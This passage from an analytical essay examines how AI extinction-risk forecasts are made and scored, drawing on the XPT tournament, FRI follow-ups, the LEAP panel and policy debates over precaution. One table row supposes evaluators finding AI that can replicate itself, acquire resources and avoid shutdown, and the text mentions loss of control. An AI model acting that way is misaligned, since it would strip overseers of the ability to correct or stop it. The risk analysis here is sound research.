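The XPT used reciprocal scoring to avoid waiting until 2100 for outcomes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, one that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

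Other answers can be just as stable. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. The researchers rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that everyone knows at least one person will work hard, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI extinction, since the XPT's participants worked on the question for months without converging.

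Reciprocal scoring has done well on questions whose answers can be checked. In the first of two studies, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. A second, the reciprocal group, competed for prizes based on how well they predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. Prizes in the control group were awarded at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

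*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the reciprocal group in this study was predicting a separate panel rather than another group like itself. The panel turned out to be more accurate than any other group on the main measure. Participants therefore had a good target and plenty of public information about how to predict it. People who forecast extinction have neither, because nobody knows which panel to trust.

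The second study resembles extinction forecasting more closely, because nobody could settle its questions. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how US deaths from Covid-19 would change under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

The two teams also forecast total deaths from the pandemic, which anyone could check later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters with excellent records had agreed about which policies would work best and still seriously underestimated the death toll. Reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that both teams make, because it rewards each team for matching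 the other.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if forecasters adjust their answers because they expect the other team to be biased, ignore evidence they think the other team hasn't seen, put in too little effort, or collude with a friend. They propose remedies such as larger teams and anonymous membership. In a survey after the Covid-19 study, seven of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. By their own account, the average difference was only about 15%.

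That difference could be much larger for extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% but expects the other team's median to be 0.38% earns most by reporting 0.38%, which is 38 times their own estimate. The reward can also be too weak to discourage careless answers. Under the squared-distance prize used in the Covid-19 study, someone who answered 0.01% when the other team's median was 0.38% would lose less than a hundredth as much as someone who was five points off on a question near 50%. Measuring distance on a logarithmic scale would fix this second problem, but the prize would still reward people for matching the other team's median instead of for being accurate.

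The XPT's organisers found that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. If people who understand other forecasters also tend to judge the world well, that is some reason to take the lower estimates seriously. But the finding may show only that those participants knew what the others would say.

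## What forecasts scored since 2024 say about the disputed estimates

Nobody can score the XPT's forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, covering AI progress, climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The results bear on a claim from each side. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who believe in AI's power choose to work on it. Hickman thinks a good record of forecasting AI progress suggests that a forecaster understands what drives it.

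### Four results that forecasters thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the paper's figures for the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text.

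| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI system to win its first gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030.

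A single surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, but four surprises are harder to dismiss. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so this combination had at most an 8.6% chance by the experts' forecasts and at most a 2.3% chance by the superforecasters'.

The results also fit the experts' view of AI better than the superforecasters'. Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts. Better language models probably explain much of the improvement on all four tests, so the results can't be treated as independent. The combined evidence for the experts' view is therefore much weaker than it would be if they were independent, when the ratios would multiply to about 65 and the evidence would be strong.

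The climate questions suggest that the experts may have led on AI because they generally expect technology to advance quickly, which would have helped them whether or not they understood AI any better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were less accurate.

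Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate across the resolved XPT questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred the superforecasters' extinction estimates to the experts' because trained forecasters had outperformed specialists in earlier research. That advantage did not appear in the XPT, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI benchmark questions.

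### Did the better forecasters fear extinction more?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This comparison therefore doesn't give governments a reason to favor the higher or lower extinction estimates.

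A small correlation could still exist, since even with all 169 participants the study would often miss a correlation of 0.1. The published summary also reports only overall short-run accuracy, while Hickman's argument concerns accuracy about AI. People who did well on the AI questions may therefore have differed from the rest in their extinction estimates.

Someone who trusts the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters equally would average their medians of 3% and 0.38% to get 1.7%. If the benchmark results led that person to give the experts three times as much weight as the superforecasters, the average would rise modestly, to 2.3%. This change assumes that whoever was right about the benchmarks is also more likely to be right about extinction, which the near-zero correlations do not support.

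### What would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier FRI study, asked participants directly which developments would change their estimates. This follow-up to the XPT brought together 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. FRI expected everyone in the concerned group to say more than 10%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the group's domain experts.

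The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
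| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

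Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three cited the response of policymakers and the public, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after realising they had largely left regulation out of their original estimate. These estimates depended heavily on what the forecasters expected governments to do.

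FRI and the participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts on four. The table shows some results for events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

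| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
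| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Governments enforce a pause in AI research for at least six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

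The row on mathematics is the closest to the olympiad result. Success there would hardly have changed the sceptics' estimates of extinction risk, and the concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if AI succeeded than if it didn't. So participants had said, two years before the olympiad result, that this kind of progress would tell them little about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same for several other popular topics, including faster economic growth and whether AI could write successful apps and academic articles on its own.

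Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That may be sensible, because a respected colleague who does so has probably learned something. It also means a group could change its estimate substantially without any member examining new evidence directly.

The best question for narrowing the gap concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would find the abilities in the first row of the table by the end of 2030. For a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the calculation goes as follows:

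1. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart.
2. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes. The gap grows to about 30 points.
3. If they don't, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points.
4. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. On average, the gap would shrink by about one point.

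Most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned side lowering its estimates if nothing happens. The sceptics could not expect to change theirs much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, since otherwise their estimate should already be higher.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The reader also suspected that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history. The XPT results have no bearing on the suspicion of bias, but they have since weakened the first point, because the superforecasters' good records came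 mostly from politics and economics and did not carry over to AI benchmarks.

### A larger panel

The XPT scored few AI questions, and most of those in the table were about tests of the kind students take. FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), covers a wider range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts by 339 experts on AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The paper lists Arvind Narayanan as a co-author, presumably the same person who co-wrote the July 2024 essay. His participation would be consistent with the essay, which supported forecasting AI milestones.

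LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks, so they are a broader group than the AI safety researchers whom the essay suspected of bias.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. Superforecasters in LEAP don't expect AI to develop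 more slowly than experts do, but the two surveys used different definitions and participants, so we can't tell from them how far anyone changed their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first presented a LEAP figure of 23% as the probability that experts gave to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. Critics, including titotal, pointed out that 23% was really the share of panellists whom experts expected to choose that scenario. A person could expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still be certain that most would not. FRI corrected the wording, as an update to its *Introducing LEAP* records. Another dispute, in February 2026, concerned forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. Good Judgment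 sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

The ninth wave returned to catastrophic risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with questions about the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. The XPT used the same 10% threshold, but differences between the two sets of forecasts could reflect different respondents as well as real changes of mind. The wave also included questions about smaller harms from AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Forecasts on these questions could eventually provide a more relevant track record than forecasts of benchmark results, because they concern damage and how governments respond to it.

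### Which way the errors run

The experts underestimated the benchmark results, and the superforecasters, who had weaker ties to the field, underestimated them by more. If the selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor describe had distorted forecasts of AI progress, the experts should have overestimated the results. These forecasts therefore don't support lowering the experts' extinction estimates because AI experts supposedly overrate AI.

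But underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating the chance that it kills everyone. An extinction estimate also depends on whether people can control powerful AI, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how governments and companies respond to early signs of danger. In the follow-up study, the sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If the sceptics' 90% rose to 100% and nothing else changed, their final median risk estimate would increase only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

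Timing gives the sceptics more reason to reconsider. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. One sceptic said his view would differ substantially if the question were about the 22nd century or later. If AI develops faster than the sceptics assumed, some of the danger they expected after 2100 could arrive before then.

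A rough calculation shows how much an earlier date for advanced AI might matter. It assumes that the risk begins when advanced AI arrives and stays the same each year. The XPT superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, so their median of 0.38% covers 40 years of risk before 2100. Moving the date to 2047 leaves 53 years and raises the estimate to about 0.5%. To reach the experts' 3%, the yearly risk would also have to be about six times higher. Faster progress might raise the yearly risk because researchers and governments would have less time to prepare, but a visible danger might make them act sooner, as some of the concerned participants thought was happening in 2023. The benchmark scores don't show which effect would be stronger.

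Forecasts of harmful events would be a better test of whether people exaggerate danger, but the XPT's results on this are inconclusive. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This doesn't clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because a rule that gives such events no chance will outscore even a perfectly calibrated forecaster until one of them occurs. If ten independent events each have a 2% chance, there is an 82% chance that none happens and the rule scores better. The XPT's short-run results therefore show that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities on four tests, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate the chance of disasters.

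## What governments should do when the estimates are unreliable

A government has to decide now whether to restrict AI development, because it can't wait until 2100 to find out whose estimate was right. Letting development continue is also a decision. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But they also note that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example. Their answer relies more on a view about when a state may limit people's freedom than on statistics.

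### Who has to justify a restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers must be able to explain to the public any forecast they act on, because the public can't ignore the consequences the way a bettor can ignore published odds. Policymakers can do this, they argue, only if the forecaster has explained the forecast first. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that "reasonable people can reject". They say explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear more of them than others. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The people and companies who benefit from such models would have to give them up because of a danger they may not believe in.

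This view also puts the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions, so Narayanan and Kapoor focus on reasons to think the estimates are too high. They would scrutinise low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify limiting freedom. They also ask for less justification when less is at stake, such as when a government wants to prepare for economic disruption, which doesn't require a forecast that every reasonable person would accept.

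The essay cites a 2018 paper on national security, Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, whose comparison with American criminal trials supports this position. Jurors should not convict a defendant just because guilt seems likely. They need concrete evidence, and a juror who feels certain because of a stereotype or hearsay doesn't have it.

A criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than almost any other decision a state makes. Police can arrest a suspect on much weaker evidence, because an arrest does less harm to the suspect than a conviction and delay can be dangerous. Rules for AI also vary widely in severity. A ban on training large models restricts a company far more than a duty to report safety tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the standard of evidence should vary with the stakes, but they don't say how much evidence a mild restriction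 would need.

Governments don't always put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. A drug company, for example, usually has to show that a new medicine is acceptably safe before selling it. People who would be exposed to a risk from AI could also use the essay's principle to reasonably reject a policy that exposes them to it because of someone else's controversial belief that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that medicines have accepted tests, while no test could show that an AI system will never contribute to human extinction, so demanding such proof would amount to a ban. That is a good argument against putting the whole burden on AI companies, but it doesn't show that people who want restrictions should bear all of it.

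### Pascal's wager

The standard way to use a probability in a decision is to multiply it by the value of the outcome, so a 10% chance of losing 50 units counts as a loss of 5. An official adds up the expected gains and losses of each option and chooses the one with the best total, or highest expected utility. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method principled but think it goes badly wrong with extinction, because some people count the loss of everyone who might ever have lived.

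*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) mentions a figure of 10⁵² future people. If that many lives are at stake, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰ saves a trillion lives on average, more than almost anything else a government could do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the loss from wrongly not believing is infinite.

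A similar problem in philosophy is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward later in return for your wallet now. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher and co-editor of the website utilitarianism.net, suggests treating such a promise as less probable in proportion to its size. A promise a thousand times larger would then be a thousand times less believable, so the stranger would gain nothing by exaggerating. But Chappell finds the astronomical stakes of preventing extinction much more credible than the mugger's promise.

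David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions those stakes, arguing that humanity is unlikely to have a vast future if every century carries a substantial risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity survives another 4 centuries on average. A policy that cuts only this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the average to 4.1. If the risk is 2% in every century, the average is 49 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises it to 49.1. The gain is a tenth of a century in both cases because, when the risk is higher, the policy prevents more of it but the future it protects is shorter.

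The result is very different if later centuries are safer. With a 20% risk now and 0.01% in every later century, the same cut would add about 200 centuries. People who expect a safer future suggest that humanity might spread to other stars, or that AI might help prevent disasters. Both forecasts concern the distant future and have even less evidence behind them than a p(doom).

A government doesn't need to decide how to value future generations, because extinction would kill the eight billion people alive today. Cutting a risk of 0.38%, the XPT superforecasters' median for AI, by a tenth would save about 3 million of them on average. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the numbers are large even without future generations. They say that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify raising spending on AI risk by orders of magnitude and considering draconian measures, such as stopping AI development.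 Their essay compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, but the wager relies on a minuscule probability and an infinite stake, whereas governments routinely prepare for disasters with a 1% chance. The calculation's possible flaw is that the 1% has no support, which is already the essay's main argument, so the comparison with Pascal adds little.

### Which policies are robust?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development. They want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to choose robust policies, which should be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

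Suppose extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units and a policy would cut its probability by a tenth. If the risk is 1%, the policy lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit. A policy that costs 1 unit is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%, and one that costs 0.1 units only if the risk is above 0.1%. The table applies this calculation to estimates from the XPT and from its follow-up study, which also counted a near-permanent collapse of civilisation.

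| Estimate of the risk | Expected benefit | Net result at a cost of 1 | Net result at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (XPT AI experts, median) | 3 | +2 | +2.9 |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters, median) | 0.38 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| 0.12% (follow-up sceptics, final median) | 0.12 | −0.88 | +0.02 |
| 0.0001% (follow-up sceptics, lowest final estimate) | 0.0001 | about −1 | about −0.1 |

The XPT's AI experts and superforecasters would both support the cheap policy but disagree about the expensive one, so the cheap policy is robust across their medians. The most sceptical forecaster would reject both, so the cheap policy isn't robust across every estimate in the table. An official looking for a robust policy therefore still has to make a judgement about probabilities when deciding which estimates to take seriously.

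The essay's own test is stricter. If the risk is negligible, so is the benefit of reducing it, and even the cheap policy fails unless it does at least 0.1 units of good in some other way, such as by making ordinary cyberattacks harder. A policy that passes would be worth adopting even if nobody worried about extinction, so that worry can help an official choose between policies that are already justified, but it can't justify one that isn't. This fits the essay's view of the burden of proof, but it means officials must reject a policy that fails at the lowest estimate in the range, even if it passes at all the higher ones.

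Aryeh Englander noticed the imbalance in a comment beneath the essay. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether governments should also make sure that they help if it is high. If the risk is 12%, the upper quartile among the XPT's AI experts, the expensive policy has a net benefit of 11 units. Rejecting it would lose those 11 units, while adopting it when the risk is negligible would waste 1. An official who wants to avoid the largest possible mistake would therefore adopt it. This rule has the opposite fault, because whoever gives the highest estimate can decide the outcome.

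Averaging the estimates prevents either extreme from determining the policy alone, but the result depends on the weight each estimate gets. An official who combines the two XPT medians would approve the expensive policy if they gave the AI experts' figure a weight of more than about 24%. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters if they had to use either group's figure, but they don't say how much more.

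### The effect of a policy

The example above assumes that the policy would cut the risk by a tenth. A second commenter under the essay pointed out that governments need an estimate of what an intervention would change, which a p(doom) doesn't provide. If the policy cut the risk by a hundredth, it would be worth a cost of 1 only if the risk were above 10%. If it had a three-in-four chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a one-in-four chance of raising it by a tenth, the threshold would be 2%.

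Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk on balance, so no p(doom) can justify them and a higher one only strengthens the case against them. If they could show that restrictions increase the risk, this would defeat the case for restrictions whether or not the estimates are reliable. But the essay doesn't defend the claim, and a reader, Englander, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's own doubts about estimating the risk undermine it.

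A forecast can also mislead an official if it already takes the official's response into account. The second commenter imagined a government certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid. The overall risk of extinction from an asteroid would then be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme because of that figure would be a mistake. For climate change, researchers can describe a world without intervention reasonably well, because companies have little reason to cut emissions on their own. AI has no such baseline, so the commenter considered probabilities useless for AI policy.

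That goes too far, because forecasters can estimate the risk both with and without a policy. Participants in the XPT's follow-up study did so for a government-enforced pause in AI research. Without a pause, the concerned group's estimate was about 200 times the sceptics'. The concerned group associated a pause with a reduction of 12.8 percentage points, about 1,300 times the sceptics' 0.01. These comparisons are rough, because each figure is a separate median and the sceptics' figures are heavily rounded. But they suggest that people can disagree more about a policy's effect on p(doom) than about p(doom) itself.

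Even these estimates don't isolate the effect of a pause. Governments are more likely to enforce a pause if they already take the danger seriously and cooperate with each other, and those conditions may reduce the risk even without one. A forecaster asked to imagine a pause will probably imagine those conditions too. To learn what the pause itself would achieve, researchers would have to ask forecasters to hold everything else constant, which is a much harder question.

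### Uncertainty is not safety

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, written before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, answered a more relaxed attitude to uncertainty from the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people try to imagine, and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

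Alexander thinks Cowen reasons that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy and tests it with an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers see approaching Earth. The situation is as uncertain as any could be, but nobody would conclude that the ship is harmless. He then considers three ways to improve Cowen's argument:

- Technologies rarely kill everyone, so the starting estimate should be very low. Alexander replies that about a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, but that in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor and wiped it out. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, so someone has to argue for one of them.
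- There may be a hundred possible futures, and extinction is only one, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander replies that the futures on such a list are not equally likely, and that anyone could lower the risk just by inventing more of them.
- Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, so people should assume that it isn't. Alexander recalls doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic who said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

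These are good replies, although the second also counts against Alexander's own claim that a person with no knowledge should answer 50%. He also doesn't address one of Cowen's better points, that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together, so people who discuss AI for a long time tend to talk themselves into pessimism. Alexander's starship example doesn't rule out this bias, which is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the estimates are inflated.

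The fallacy doesn't describe Narayanan and Kapoor's argument very well either. They say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but that nobody can know for sure. They oppose restrictions because advocates haven't justified them, and this argument doesn't assume that AI is safe. They would commit the fallacy only if they treated the lack of a reliable estimate as evidence that the risk is low.

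Both sides use aliens as an example, and their examples show where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people announcing, without evidence, that aliens will probably land. Alexander imagines that astronomers can already see the ship. A government should ignore the announcement but prepare for the ship, even though it has no past landings from which to calculate a probability in either case. AI is more like the ship because AI systems exist and are improving, but nobody has observed the loss of control that would make AI deadly.

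Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this kind of reasoning when they discuss the Metaculus forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They accept the forecast only in its narrow, exam-based sense, but they say that if they thought AI would really match human intelligence by then, they would favour making the safe transition to it a global priority. They would do so because of a forecast of what AI can do, without first needing a reliable probability of extinction.

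### A minimal argument for precaution

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, tries to get by with as few assumptions as possible. He addresses philosophers who dismiss AI risk altogether, not Narayanan and Kapoor. His argument has four steps:

1. People will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that they will do so within five years.
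2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive this for long.
3. Even if AI advances slowly, people could gradually lose power to it.
4. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk. Such a risk calls for urgent research and investment in precautions.

Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of extinction. Someone who accepted that figure and thought humanity had a 90% chance of surviving superintelligence would put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. In the example with 1,000 units, that risk would only just justify the policy that costs 0.1 and would be far too low to justify the one that costs 1. Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept his conclusion if it meant more research and cheap protective measures, since neither requires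 a government to restrict AI development.

Readers of the post disputed both the 1% figure and the idea that precautions would work. One argued that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, and that current language models lack abilities it would need. Chappell replied that it is much more likely in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The reader also argued that companies and governments already pay attention to AI risk, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a credible danger justifies spending money on a precaution only if the precaution might reduce the danger.

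Another reader pointed out that nobody can check such a small probability. If the next decade passes without superintelligence, a person who gave it a 2% chance and a person who gave it a 0.002% chance can both think they were right.

A post on Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism, criticised the "nontrivial probability gambit". It opens with a passage arguing that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, no matter how many credible models imply that they are low. Suppose the stakes are 1 million units under one model and 1 unit under every other. If the first model deserves 1% credence, the average is about 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from that model. If it deserves 0.001%, the average is about 11. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the credence given to the first model, which a writer may have picked because it sounds modest.

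In that criticism, Thorstad argues against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a major priority now. He doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but he makes nearly the same demand, that people who give a surprising claim a significant probability should support it with extensive argument. Chappell answers that people disagree about which claims are surprising, and he finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions very implausible. For example, he thinks Thorstad is far too sure that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. Bio(un)ethical's podcast interview *#18 David Thorstad* covers Thorstad's reasons for thinking that people overestimate existential risks and his views on reasoning about them under uncertainty.

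That answer works in a debate between philosophers, where neither side has to prove its starting assumptions to the other, but it works less well for a government. If two reasonable people disagree about whether superintelligence is surprising, neither view can justify limiting anyone's freedom under the essay's principle.

### What a single probability leaves out

Friedman and Zeckhauser explain how an official could take an estimate seriously without treating it as being as reliable as the odds in a card game. The last column of the table shows how their three parts of confidence apply to AI.

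| Part of confidence | What it measures | Estimates of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How little the estimate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand | Low, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart plausible estimates are | The middle half of the XPT's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much further study could change the estimate | In the XPT follow-up, the best question would move a typical concerned person from 22.9% to 30.5% or 19.4%, and a typical sceptic hardly at all |

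A probability estimate, the range around it and the strength of the evidence behind it can vary separately. Climate forecasts have reliable evidence because they are based on detailed simulations, but their range is still wide because different models give substantially different results. Someone with a very strong prior belief can have no doubt about the answer and little evidence for it. An official who is given only "3%" cannot tell how wide the range is or how strong the evidence is.

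Friedman and Zeckhauser use two decisions by President George W. Bush to show why reliable evidence matters. His administration justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by claiming that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts had based that judgement on circumstantial evidence and Saddam's past behaviour, and their published reports didn't make clear how much it depended on prior beliefs. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he reported this conclusion with low confidence because his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat and a low-confidence judgement made an attack hard to justify.

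The Syrian case is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want from governments. Officials thought the danger was probably real but declined to use force because they couldn't show enough evidence for it. Bush could reconsider if his analysts found more of the programme, but a government that waits for similar evidence about AI may not get the chance to reconsider.

Under standard decision theory, the quality of the evidence is no reason to treat the 2003 and 2007 judgements differently. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that expected utility is the same whether a probability is known exactly or is the average of an uncertain range. In the example with 1,000 units, an unreliable 3% justifies the same spending as a reliable 3%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability still matters, because many people consider it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification. Calling the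 estimates unreliable is therefore a stronger objection to coercion than to spending public money.

Officials seem able to use these distinctions. In one experiment, national security professionals recruited through the National War College took all three parts of confidence into account when they judged high-stakes decisions. In another, untrained people recruited online could tell the three parts apart when making political forecasts. Forecasters could therefore report all three with their estimates and expect officials to understand the differences.

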